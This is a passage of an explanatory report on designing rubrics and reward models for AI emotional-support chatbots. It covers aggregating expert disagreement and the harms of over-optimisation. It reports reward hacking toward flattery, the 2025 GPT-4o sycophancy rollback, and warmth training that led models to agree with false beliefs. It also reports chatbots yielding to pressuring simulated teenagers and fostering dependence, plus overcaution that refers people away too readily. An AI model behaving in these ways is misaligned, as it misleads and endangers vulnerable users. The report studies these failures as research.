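For criterion 9, asking a judge which of two replies uses its approach more skilfully may work better. Comparing replies is usually easier than scoring each one on its own, and it can still separate two replies that would both pass. The comparison is harder when the replies use different approaches, because the judge has to weigh a good reflection against a good plan and may favour the school of therapy they prefer. Such pairs could count as ties unless one reply is clearly worse by the standards of its own approach.

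### Should each case have its own criteria?

General criteria can miss what matters in a particular message. For the person whose partner left, a clinician might add that a reply shouldn't assume they have a friend to call. HealthBench's criteria, written by physicians, are similarly specific. In *HealthBench-Psych*, Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 20 models on the benchmark's 610 conversations related to mental health. The best model scored about 0.63 out of 1, so the criteria can still distinguish between models. In three model families, the newest release tested scored below its predecessor. The team warns that the scores are not evidence that a model is safe or effective for mental health support.

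Writing good criteria for each case is hard. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful way to test them, developed in a study of AI-written medical notes. A clinician picked the best and worst of several notes, then wrote a rubric. An automated judge scored both notes three times with that rubric. The team accepted the rubric only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest score. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed.

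Passing the test shows that a rubric reflects its author's opinion, but another clinician may disagree. In the later experiments, rankings from two clinicians' accepted rubrics for the same case correlated at only 0.38 to 0.43. Ignoring ties, two such rubrics would put about 70% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. Agreement on supportive replies could be even lower, because a medical note can at least be checked against what was said in the appointment.

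Case-specific criteria therefore work best alongside the general ones. A clinician could write one or two for each training message, mostly about mistakes that replies to it are likely to make, and check them with Shah's test. The general criteria would keep the reward from depending entirely on one clinician's view of each case.

### Criteria that nearly every model passes

A criterion that every candidate reply passes adds the same amount to every score, so it has no effect on which reply wins. Fluency in Kardia-R1 is close to this, since GPT-4o and all the fine-tuned models scored at least 4.87 out of 5. Supportive conversation in K-Bench is even closer, with models averaging 99.8 out of 100. Criteria 6, 8 and 9 also made no difference to the ranking of R, Q and P.

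Developers should still keep some criteria that models already pass, as safeguards. Those three would separate R from a flattering reply or a list of ten unrelated tips, and a model might start producing such replies if nothing discouraged them. Safety failures rose when Huang and colleagues removed their penalty, which suggests the risk is real. But developers should leave these criteria out of any headline average, because near-perfect scores would hide the differences that remain. Harder test messages would also help, such as ones from users who are angry, who want the chatbot to take their side or who reject its first suggestion.

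### Is a school-neutral rubric just another theory?

The rubric favours one account of therapy to some extent. Its second layer assumes that understanding, agreement and adaptation help people with most problems, which is close to the common-factors account. A behavioural therapist might object that the rubric gives as many points for a good conversation as for a technique that works. A psychodynamic therapist might object to criterion 10, since unexplained questions can be productive. Many therapists mix approaches, so they may find "one coherent approach" too restrictive, although a mixture with a clear purpose should pass.

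The rubric also slightly favors reflective replies over ones that suggest an action, because a reply that asks for nothing automatically passes criterion 10. One remedy would be to treat the criterion as not applicable to such replies. In the worked example, R would then score 4 out of 5, or 0.80, and fall just behind Q at 0.83. Even a small drafting decision can therefore determine which reply ranks higher when the evidence doesn't show which is better.

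Despite these objections, the rubric is less partisan than the narrow ones. A skilled person-centred, cognitive or behavioural therapist could write a reply that meets all its criteria, whereas a purely reflective reply could never earn a narrow rubric's point for homework. The evidence for the shared tasks is still modest, and much of it comes from clients' own ratings.

Developers can test a rubric for bias against particular schools of therapy. They could ask experienced therapists from several schools to write their best replies to the same messages, then have judges use the rubric to score the replies without knowing who wrote them. If one school's replies consistently scored lower, the developers could find the criteria responsible. They should remove or rewrite those criteria unless there was evidence that the lower-scoring replies helped people less.

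## How can a reward keep expert disagreement instead of averaging it away?

A developer can preserve expert disagreement by recording who gave each rating and learning more than one score from the ratings. The chatbot still has to send a single reply, so somebody must decide whose view counts in which situation. Keeping the scores separate makes that decision visible and lets it vary between users. This approach works better for disagreements about style than about danger.

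### What averaging does

Suppose a person-centred expert and a cognitive expert score replies to the person whose partner left. The person-centred expert gives R, which reflects the feeling, a 5 and gives Q, which questions the word "always", a 2. The cognitive expert does the reverse. A third reply blends the two, and both experts give it 3.6. (Each score is an average over several criteria, so fractions are possible.)

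| How the developer combines the scores | R | Q | Blend | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.6 | Blend |
| Lower of the two scores | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3.6 | Blend |
| 60% weight on the person-centred expert | 3.8 | 3.2 | 3.6 | R |
| 60% weight on the cognitive expert | 3.2 | 3.8 | 3.6 | Q |

The blend has the highest average, although it is neither expert's first choice. If half of users share each expert's taste and everyone must get the same reply, the blend is the best option by a small margin. But if the developer could tell the two kinds of user apart, each could get a reply that scores 5 instead of 3.6. The average doesn't show that this improvement is possible.

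A compromise between two experts' responses can also be worse than either one. If one expert would reassure a compulsive checker and another would not, a compromise that offers a little reassurance could undermine exposure therapy without giving much comfort.

### How a 60/40 split becomes 100/0

Most reward models learn from choices, not scores. If 60% of experts prefer R to Q, the Bradley-Terry model sets the gap between their rewards at

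$$r(R) - r(Q) = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} \approx 0.41$$

This gap records the split accurately. The trouble comes when the developer trains a chatbot on it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the standard formula for the ideal result of that training:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability that the chatbot writes reply $y$ before this training, $\pi^*$ is the probability afterwards, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the training favours high rewards. The table assumes that the chatbot was equally likely to write R or Q before this training.

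| $\beta$ | Chance of R | Chance of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 88% | 12% |
| 10 | 98% | 2% |
| 20 | 99.97% | 0.03% |

A strongly optimised model gives the reply most experts prefer almost every time. Many developers discard the minority's view even before optimisation by recording only the majority's choice for each pair of replies, which makes a 60/40 split look the same as a unanimous vote.

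LLM judges also tend to pick a winner even when people disagree about which reply is better. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) studied two sets of general chatbot requests for which several people had compared each pair of replies. In one set, an LLM judge picked a winner in 74% of the pairs people disagreed on and 73% of the pairs they agreed on.

### Why preference learning resembles a Borda count

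Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved a more general result. They asked what a Bradley-Terry reward model learns when raters belong to groups that the data don't identify, such as schools of therapy. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it ranks replies by their Borda count, a voting rule named after the 18th-century Frenchman Jean-Charles de Borda:

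$$B(y) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{y' \in A} P(y \succ y')$$

$A$ is the set of candidate replies, and $P(y \succ y')$ is the share of raters who prefer $y$ to $y'$. A reply's Borda count is therefore its average chance of being preferred to another candidate. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying mathematics to Ernst Zermelo.

A Borda count ignores how much each choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises on college admissions. Most of its users are well off and would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while a minority badly need to know about it. The majority's mild preference wins, and the chatbot stops mentioning the grant. A chatbot that offers emotional support could drop crisis-line numbers in the same way.

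Borda counts also favour replies that nobody minds much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with three equally large groups. One strongly prefers long summaries, one strongly prefers short ones, and the third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each give an average satisfaction of 1.33, against 1.00 for medium ones. Yet medium summaries win about 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the other two, so they have the highest Borda count. The margin is tiny, but strong optimisation would enlarge it.

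The result can also depend on which replies the developer compares. In the first section, R beat Q, Q beat P and P beat R, each by two votes to one, so all three tied. Suppose the developer adds a paraphrase of P that the practitioners rank just as they rank P. Q now has two rivals that it usually beats, so its average chance of winning rises to 56%, compared with 50% for P and 44% for R. Q comes first, although no practitioner has changed their ranking of the original three. Shirali and colleagues found this sensitivity in real opinions too. Using estimates from 1,519 survey questions, they could change the Borda ranking in 20% of cases just by changing how often each answer appeared in comparisons.

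Borda counts rank replies by average satisfaction if the hidden differences between raters add the same kind of random variation to every reply. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that without an assumption like this, anonymous comparisons can't reveal the average, no matter how many comparisons the developer collects.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much average satisfaction could be lost when users' preferences differ. They describe a standard reward model as fitting a "mythical" user who stands in for everyone. Suppose people who find one reply perfect and another worthless choose the perfect one 98% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, then for some populations no method can guarantee more than about half of the average satisfaction that would be possible with full knowledge of everyone's preferences. This is a worst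 case, and real users may be much easier to satisfy.

In theory, Nash learning comes closest to that limit. It looks for a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat in a vote, rather than reducing comparisons to one score per reply. For R, Q and P, it would send each a third of the time. According to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a chatbot trained this way beat one trained in the standard way in 59.8% of comparisons on summarising text, but the optimisation is harder. Nash learning also wouldn't preserve the minority's preference in the 60/40 example, because if R beats every rival in a majority vote, the winning mixture is R every time.

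### A separate score for each outlook

Jafari and colleagues recommend "framework-declared annotation", in which experts state their clinical outlook before they start rating. The developer can then learn a score $r_k$ for each outlook $k$ and combine the scores with explicit weights:

$$R(x,y) = \sum_k w_k(x)\, r_k(x,y)$$

The weights $w_k(x)$ add up to 1 and can depend on the situation $x$. If they are always equal, the reward is again the plain average. In the example above, the blend scores highest only when the person-centred expert's weight is between about 47% and 53%. Outside that range, R or Q scores highest, so even a modest reason to favour one outlook changes the reply.

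Jafari and colleagues suggest weighting experts according to the product, so a crisis service could favor those whose outlook suits crises. They admit this doesn't work for a general-purpose chatbot, which may be talking to someone curious about coping strategies or someone in acute danger. Nobody has yet shown how to switch outlooks reliably during a conversation.

Experts' descriptions of their own standards may also be a poor guide to how they rate. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) used a language model to predict the scores that nine experts had given to business proposals. They first adapted the model using example ratings and each expert's professional background. Adding the expert's stated criteria made the predictions less accurate for seven of the nine, by up to 13 percentage points. The experts wrote down their criteria after rating, so some may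 have been rationalising, and declaring an outlook in advance might work better. A developer should still check that a declared outlook predicts a rater's scores before building a reward on it.

A simpler first step is to store an anonymous identifier with every rating. With only one choice from each person, researchers can't tell whether a group is indifferent between R and Q or sharply divided. Shirali and colleagues showed that knowing which pairs of choices came from the same person is enough to estimate how much preferences vary and to partly correct training for that variation.

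### Predicting the spread of ratings

A reward model can also predict a range of scores for each reply. In the version by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the chance that a rater prefers reply $a$ to reply $b$ is

$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts the gap between the means into a probability using the bell curve. In the example, R and Q would each have a mean of 3.5 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the blend would have a mean of 3.6 and a standard deviation near zero.

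Zhang and colleagues tested whether such models can tell pairs of replies that divide people from pairs on which they agree. On a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, ordinary Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. A version that predicted means and spreads scored 0.58 and 0.62 on the two datasets, and it predicted which reply people preferred as well as the ordinary models did. A model that predicted the share of people giving each rating from 1 to 5 scored 0.65. Even this model would miss many of the divisive pairs.

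A developer can use the spread cautiously by scoring each reply near the bottom of its predicted range. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this rule on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time, compared with 13% for the best cautious model. The cautious model was slightly less accurate at judging helpfulness (66%, compared with 68%).

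The cautious rule makes sense for harm, because one expert may have noticed a real danger. It would be a bad choice for style, because it penalises any reply that some experts dislike. In the table above, taking the lower score increases the blend's lead from 0.1 to 1.6 points. A developer could use the lowest score for safety criteria and the separate scores for everything else.

### Choosing a jury

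A predicted spread shows how much raters disagree, but not who disagrees. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, addressed this by training a model to predict how each individual rater would judge something new. The task was to rate how toxic online comments were, from 0 to 4. The procedure has four steps:

1. The developer decides who should sit on a 12-person jury, for example six women and six men.
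2. The software draws many such juries at random from the real raters.
3. It predicts each juror's rating and averages the ratings within each jury.
4. The verdict is the median of those averages, so a few badly predicted jurors have little effect.

The model's predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 points on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that predicted the same rating for every juror. When 18 online community moderators chose their own juries, 14% of the decisions changed.

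For supportive replies, a jury could vary with the problem, with more exposure specialists when someone describes compulsions and more bereavement counsellors when someone has lost a parent. The obstacle is a lack of data. Gordon and colleagues had 17,280 raters, each of whom had labelled at least 20 comments. Jafari's three psychiatrists each rated 360 replies, which might be enough to imitate those three people but not to represent psychiatrists in general. A jury also makes the developer state whose ratings count, but its verdict is still an average, so when two jurors want opposite things, the result can still be a compromise between them.

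### Training only on agreed differences

A developer could instead ignore the disputed pairs and teach the chatbot only what everyone accepts. If one rater from each of $K$ groups judges a pair, Shirali and colleagues show that

$$P(\text{all prefer } y_1 \mid \text{all agree}) = \sigma(K \cdot \bar{\Delta})$$

where $\bar{\Delta}$ is the average difference in reward between $y_1$ and $y_2$ across the groups, and $\sigma$ is the Bradley-Terry function from the first section. A developer can therefore recover the average preference from unanimous pairs alone, but only by correcting for $K$.

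The correction is easy to forget, but without it, training on unanimous votes exaggerates the majority's view. Suppose three raters each independently have a 60% chance of preferring R to Q. All three agree only 28% of the time, and when they do, they choose R 77% of the time. Training on those votes without the correction would turn a 60/40 preference into 77/23.

In a simulation with three groups who preferred replies of different lengths, the corrected method raised a reward model's agreement with the true average preference from 89.6% to 93.9%. However, the researchers kept drawing new votes on each pair until all three groups agreed, so they lost no data. Real developers would lose a lot, since 24% and 39% of pairs in Zhang's datasets divided people. Shirali and colleagues also proved that with more than three groups, any method that trains a chatbot directly on votes must discard the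 disputed pairs to recover the average reliably. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each group, which takes more compute and storage.

Treating disputed pairs as ties also has the drawback of preserving the chatbot's existing habits. By the formula for $\pi^*$, when two replies get equal rewards, training leaves the ratio of their probabilities unchanged. If the chatbot already wrote reflective replies nine times as often as questioning ones, it would continue to do so, even though no expert had chosen that ratio.

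### Firm limits on harm, freedom above them

Experts can disagree about the best reply and still agree that some replies are unacceptable. A reward could reject any reply that an expert considers dangerous and choose freely among the rest:

$$\text{maximise } R(x,y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \min_k h_k(x,y) \ge \tau$$

Here $h_k$ is the safety score from expert $k$, and $\tau$ is the lowest score the developer will accept. The minimum requirements in the previous section's rubric work similarly, but don't give every expert a veto.

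Giving each expert a veto can block too many safe replies. If each expert wrongly objects to 5% of safe replies, and their mistakes are unrelated, three experts will block 14% of safe replies and ten will block 40%. In Jafari's study, a veto on boundaries and disclaimers with a pass mark of 3 would have let Rater C alone block at least 92% of the replies. It seems better to limit vetoes to specific dangers that experts can define in advance, such as encouraging an overdose.

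Too much caution also hurts people. Jafari and colleagues warn that a chatbot that ends supportive conversations too readily and refers people elsewhere may do the most harm to people who can't afford a professional. Too little caution mainly endangers people in acute crisis.

Developers also need to check that their LLM judge applies the limits. When people disagreed about whether a chatbot should answer a risky request, the judge in Zhang and colleagues' study preferred the answer 68% of the time and the refusal 18%.

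### Letting the user choose the style

If two styles are safe and experts are divided, the user's preference is a reasonable way to choose between them. Therapy researchers have tested whether people do better when they get the treatment they want. *The impact of patient choice on uptake, adherence, and outcomes* (Johnson, Radunz and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 30 studies with 7,055 participants. People who chose their treatment, or happened to get the one they preferred, ended with slightly less depression ($d = 0.17$, 95% range 0.08 to 0.27). The odds of dropping out were 1.46 times as high for people who didn't get their preferred treatment. If 20% of people drop out of a treatment they wanted, about 27% would drop out otherwise.

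Earlier meta-analyses disagree about outcomes. One from 2018 found a benefit of 0.28, while another found no effect on depression or anxiety. Both found that fewer people dropped out when they got what they preferred.

The design of the trials may explain some of this. In many, researchers ask people what they prefer and then assign treatments at random. People who don't get their choice may do worse out of disappointment, which would make matching look more useful than it is. In a stricter design, researchers randomize who gets a choice at all. Three of the seven depression studies with that design found a benefit, and none of the three anxiety studies did. Johnson and colleagues had too few strict trials to pool them separately.

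An effect of 0.17 is below the 0.25 that Flückiger and colleagues cite as clinically relevant, but about as large as CBT's average lead over other therapies. It may overstate what a chatbot could gain, because in 43% of the studies the choice was between therapy and antidepressants, which differ far more than R and Q do. *Choosing between Internet-based psychodynamic versus cognitive behavioral therapy for depression* cites evidence that matching may matter less when both options are talking therapies. No study in Johnson's review examined choice in adolescents, many of whom ask chatbots for this kind of advice.

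Clients have preferences about more than the school of therapy. *Psychoanalytic and cognitive-behavior therapy of chronic depression* distinguishes preferences about the treatment, the therapist as a person, and the therapist's role, such as giving advice or mainly listening. Of these, the role is the easiest for a chatbot to offer. *Assessing Patient Preferences* describes a German version of a questionnaire about these preferences, the Cooper-Norcross Inventory of Preferences, but a chatbot could just ask, "Would you like me to listen, help you look at that thought, or plan something for tomorrow?" The answer would point to R, Q or P.

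In training, the developer could add such an answer to some prompts and reward replies that follow it well. This differs from rewarding a thumbs-up because the user states the wish before seeing the reply, so the chatbot can't earn the reward by flattering them afterwards. *Patient preference in psychological treatment and associations with self-reported outcome*, a survey in England and Wales, found that most patients wanted at least one part of their therapy tailored to them. Those whose wishes went unmet were less likely to call their therapy helpful, though the survey can't show that this was the reason.

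Users can reasonably choose whether the chatbot listens or helps them plan, but their wishes shouldn't override the requirements on safety and fairness. A user might ask the chatbot to confirm that their former partner is a monster, or to promise once more that the stove is off. Halpern and colleagues note that personalisation can reinforce what people already believe.

### When disagreement isn't worth keeping

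Some disagreement is just error. Zhang and colleagues found that mistakes in the replies, which some raters may have missed or judged differently, played a part in 14% of disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other. Reply length was a more common cause, at 38% and 44%. Both datasets contain ordinary chatbot requests, so the shares could be quite different for emotional support.

The same expert's ratings can also vary over time. When Lin and colleagues asked their experts to rate some proposals again about three months later, only 37.5% of the scores were the same, although none moved by more than one point. A separate reward model for each expert would partly learn this noise unless the developer first used repeat ratings to filter it out.

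Training can remove some disagreement too, as the high agreement on concrete suicide-safety items showed. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more discussion would settle the rest, because some experts would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. That objection is fair where values differ, but it doesn't apply when an expert has made a mistake.

Jafari and colleagues therefore recommend measuring reliability separately for each dimension, such as empathy or active listening, before deciding how to combine ratings. Developers can average the ratings on dimensions where experts agree and use another method for the rest. In the Jafari study, no dimension would qualify for averaging based on one psychiatrist's ratings.

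They also recommend that disagreement trigger either human review or more conservative behavior from the chatbot. Human review is practical while a developer is preparing training data, but much harder during a live conversation late at night. "More conservative" is also ambiguous, because the psychiatrists disagreed about what a careful reply looks like.

In a crisis, a chatbot needs to follow a single procedure even when experts disagree. If someone writes that they have taken an overdose, the response should not depend on which expert's score won, and the chatbot can't pick at random from three clinical philosophies or ask which style the person prefers. The developer needs to settle on the procedure beforehand with clinicians who work in emergencies, and train the chatbot to follow it consistently. The developer can still record the experts' objections and reconsider the procedure later.

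### Who counts as an expert?

All these methods depend on who does the rating. Jafari and colleagues point out that patients, carers, peer support workers (who draw on their own experience of mental illness) and community health workers also know something about good help. They expect including these groups to increase the disagreement.

Clinicians and former patients are still worth including. A psychiatrist is better placed to recognise a dangerous remark about medication, and someone who has been suicidal may be better placed to recognise a sentence that would have made them stop talking. But neither kind of experience shows what helps most people, since a former patient knows mainly what helped one person and a clinician rarely learns what happened to patients who left treatment.

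Developers could ask clinicians to judge risk and technique, and people with lived experience to judge whether a reply feels dismissive or intrusive, instead of pooling everyone's overall scores. Where both groups answer the same question, developers can keep their scores separate and choose the weights openly. Shirali and colleagues call how to combine people's preferences a social and policy question, not purely a technical one. Jafari and colleagues want developers to disclose whose perspectives shaped a system. Users could then find out, for example, that three psychiatrists trained in one country had defined a good reply for everybody.

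## What goes wrong when a model is trained hard on such a score?

A model trained hard on a score for good support tends to learn to give replies that raise the score without helping anyone. It may flatter users, go along with their mistakes, encourage them to depend on it or repeat the same soothing phrases. Choosing the expert raters carefully and keeping their disagreements visible doesn't prevent this, because their ratings are only a proxy for whether people get better.

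### How a good score stops working

As an invented example, suppose a judge gives a reply one point for each sentence that validates the user's feelings, up to four. The first two such sentences help, but more make the reply cloying and leave no room for anything else. Replies with zero, one, two, three and four of them bring the user 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0 points of benefit.

Before training, the chatbot writes no validating sentences in 50% of its replies, one in 30%, two in 15%, three in 4% and four in 1%. Across these replies, score and benefit correlate at 0.80, much more strongly than alliance and outcome do in therapy. A developer who checked the score at this stage would have good reason to trust it.

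The table applies the formula from the previous section, in which $\beta$ sets how strongly training favours high scores.

| $\beta$ | Average score | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 0.8 | 1.6 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3.9 | 0.2 |

The score rises all the way down the table. The benefit rises with it at first, peaks when $\beta$ is about 1 and then falls below its starting point. This pattern is called over-optimisation. By the last row, 93% of replies contain four validating sentences, and the correlation between score and benefit is −0.98. The developer's early check was accurate, but it covered a mix of replies that the chatbot no longer writes.

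Developers usually keep $\beta$ low by penalising the model for moving too far from its starting point. But in real training they see only the score column, and they can't tell from it when to stop.

### Flattery

In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT made the model noticeably sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company finished releasing the update on a Friday, noticed a problem by Sunday and began rolling it back on Monday.

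The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Its automatic tests gave good results before the release, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for flattery and released the update anyway. It later called this the wrong decision.

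The episode resembles what the table shows, but it wasn't a controlled experiment, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. Nobody has isolated the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. A compliment is less likely to improve long-term satisfaction than short-term feedback, but both measure what users like.

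Controlled experiments show more directly how agreeable replies affect people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute where online readers had judged them to be in the wrong, but they didn't know about that judgment. They read an AI reply that sided either with them or with the online readers. In the third, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either did or didn't flatter them.

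| Experiment | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with warm or neutral wording | 62% higher with flattery | 28% lower |
| Imagined dispute, with replies labelled human or AI | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 25% higher | 10% lower |

Participants rated the flattering replies as better, trusted the flattering models more and were keener to use them again, even though these replies made them less willing to apologise. A reward based on their approval would have favoured the flattering replies.

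The effects were smallest in the most realistic experiment, and Cheng and colleagues measured intentions, not whether anyone later made amends. In the imagined disputes, the critical reply may have caused part of the gap by making people less sure of themselves. But the effects went in the same direction in every experiment. If the person whose partner left on Sunday hears that the partner never deserved them, they may feel better and be less likely to ring and apologise for their part in the breakup.

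### Warmth and accuracy

The first of those experiments also varied the tone of the replies. Warm, human-sounding wording did not significantly change people's judgement compared with neutral wording. So a kind tone seems harmless when the content stays the same, but training a model to sound kind can change the content.

For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their meaning. They trained five models on the rewritten replies, then tested them on general knowledge, medical questions, common falsehoods and conspiracy theories. The original models were wrong on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the test.

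| What the user's message contained | Extra errors after warmth training |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 percentage points |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a mistaken belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a mistaken belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In the team's example, a user feels down about everything and thinks the Earth is flat. The warm model sympathises and agrees that the Earth is flat. A wrong answer about medication would matter more, and people asking about medication may well be upset.

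To check whether any extra training would have this effect, the team trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models were about as accurate as the originals, or more so. The warm models did as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest scored lower on one. A developer who ran only those tests could have missed the problem.

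Ibrahim and colleagues trained the models to imitate warm replies instead of rewarding them for warmth, so the experiment shows a drawback of warmth, not of reward training itself. The five models are also old. Instructing a model to be warm had a smaller and less consistent effect, which suggests that the drawback depends on how the model is made warm.

### Relief now, trouble later

Some replies are accurate, kind and welcome, and still make a problem worse. Suppose someone with social anxiety dreads a party, and a chatbot agrees that they can stay at home. Their anxiety drops at once, but that relief makes staying at home more tempting next time, and they don't get to learn that the party might have been bearable. Reassurance can strengthen a compulsion in the same way.

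Suppose someone asks a chatbot every evening whether the stove is off. Reassurance cuts their anxiety from 8 to 2 on a ten-point scale, but it is back at 8 the next evening. Helping them tolerate the doubt cuts it only from 8 to 6 on the first evening, but each evening starts one point lower than the last. A reward for the drop in anxiety during each conversation would give reassurance 6 points every time and the better approach at most 2. By the ninth evening, the better approach would get no points, because the person's anxiety would already be at 0 when the conversation started.

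Immediate relief is a poor guide in conditions like these, but comfort can still be appropriate in other cases. Someone whose partner has just left may need comforting, and a person who asks once whether a symptom is serious needs an answer. The chatbot has to recognize when someone keeps asking the same question, and a score for a single reply can't reward that.

### Giving in to a user who insists

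A model can respond well at first and then give in. *SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 32,555 conversations between 18 chatbots and a language model playing teenagers aged 13 to 17. Each conversation ran for up to 20 exchanges. Twelve clinicians helped to write the 106 scenarios and 22 safety criteria. At certain points, the researchers copied the conversation and gave the teenager a different response in each copy, such as accepting a refusal in one and continuing to press in another. Another language model judged the results.

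Chatbots failed 43.3% of the applicable criteria when they had no special instructions, and 24.9% when a prompt told them that the user was a teenager and asked them to put safety first. These rates count the worst version of each scenario, so they overstate how often a single conversation goes wrong. Mock and colleagues found that, without the prompt, chatbots failed 19.9% of the criteria in versions where the teenager accepted outside help and 23.7% where the teenager declined it.

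The next table shows how many percentage points the failure rate rose when the teenager pushed back instead of accepting a limit.

| Criterion | Without the teen-aware prompt | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Not helping with substance misuse | 11.9 | 4.0 |
| Not diagnosing mental health conditions | 11.8 | 9.9 |
| Not giving personal medication advice | 9.7 | 7.7 |

The prompt helped with substance misuse but made little difference to diagnosis under pressure. Chatbots missed indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of cases with or without the prompt.

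Nine of the chatbots saved their reasoning, so the researchers could see some of what preceded a reply. In 6% of cases, the chatbot identified a risk in its reasoning but skipped or postponed a step that the criteria required, almost always because the teenager had already refused it. The judge failed 68% of those replies. Respecting a refusal is usually polite, but in these cases it left a possible danger unexamined. A reward based on user approval would strengthen the habit.

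*SAFE-Teen* tested finished products, so it can't show whether reward training caused any of this. Its teenagers were simulated, and no real teenager checked whether they were convincing. The ratings are reasonably reliable. The judge matched the majority of three clinicians on 91% of 612 items, although most of those concerned only whether a criterion applied. On the 58 items where both had scored the reply itself, their agreement (alpha) was 0.66, compared with 0.55 among the clinicians.

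### Dependence

If a reward counts return visits or long conversations, a lonely user who stops seeing friends looks like a success. Cheng and colleagues found that a single flattering exchange made people more eager to return. Mock and colleagues also cite experiments in which supportive conversations with an AI changed how much people preferred AI companionship. Neither result shows that people become dependent, which would take much longer to develop. The concern is use that replaces time with other people, since for someone isolated, frequent use may be better than talking to no one.

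In *SAFE-Teen*, chatbots failed the criterion on emotional dependence in 54% of cases without the teen-aware prompt and 15% with it. Most of the improvement was partial, since the share of replies that only partly met the criterion rose from 42% to 67%. Without the prompt, failures were 17.6 percentage points more common when the teenager declined outside help than when they accepted it, and the prompt reduced this difference to 1.6 points. This suggests a clear instruction can prevent much of the problem, at least within one conversation.

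One transcript shows how a chatbot can gradually give in to a user. A simulated 14-year-old who had talked to GPT-5.6 Luna every night for ten months asked it to say "I love you". The chatbot kindly explained that it had no feelings and suggested telling someone trustworthy about the nightly chats. When the teenager kept asking, it agreed to say the words as pretence, and some messages later it wrote them without explanation. The teenager immediately asked to hear them again.

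A reward based on the user's next message would have penalised each refusal in that conversation, because each one led to another unhappy plea. Giving in brought only brief relief, as it did with the stove.

### Stock phrases

Training can also narrow the range of a model's replies. If "That sounds really hard" scores slightly better than the alternatives, the model will use it more and more, and a person who found it comforting at first may find it hollow by the fifth message.

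Wang, Liu and colleagues, in *PEER*, noticed increasingly repetitive replies late in training when they used a reward model to train a small model for emotional support. Their remedy was to cut the reward for redundant replies:

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i}{(1+\tau s_i^{\text{hist}})(1+\tau s_i^{\text{group}})}$$

Here $r_i$ is the original reward for reply $i$, and $\tilde r_i$ is the reduced one. $s_i^{\text{hist}}$ is the reply's average similarity to earlier messages in the conversation, and $s_i^{\text{group}}$ is its average similarity to the other replies the model has just generated for the same message. The factor $\tau$ is close to 0 for very short replies and close to 1 for longer ones, so a "hello" loses almost no reward.

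Suppose a stock reply scores 2.5 points and has similarities of 0.6 to the history and 0.9 to the other candidates. With $\tau$ at 1, its reward falls to $2.5/(1.6 \times 1.9) = 0.82$. A fresher reply that scores 2.0 points, with similarities of 0.3 and 0.4, gets a higher reward of $2.0/(1.3 \times 1.4) = 1.10$.

With this change, the trained model's diversity score rose from 67.9 to 78.5 out of 100, and its empathy score rose slightly, from 91.0 to 92.7. The evidence that reward training caused the repetition is weaker, because the model scored only 62.6 for diversity before any reward training. The change made almost no difference on a separate measure of repeated wording. The team had also switched off the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, which may have made the repetition worse.

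The safety score fell from 96.3 to 91.6 when Wang and colleagues added the remedy. They didn't establish why, but a penalty for repetition could discourage a model from repeating necessary advice. *SAFE-Teen*, for example, requires a chatbot to keep encouraging someone in immediate danger to get help until they are safe. Exempting such messages from the penalty would be sensible.

### When the score is too cautious

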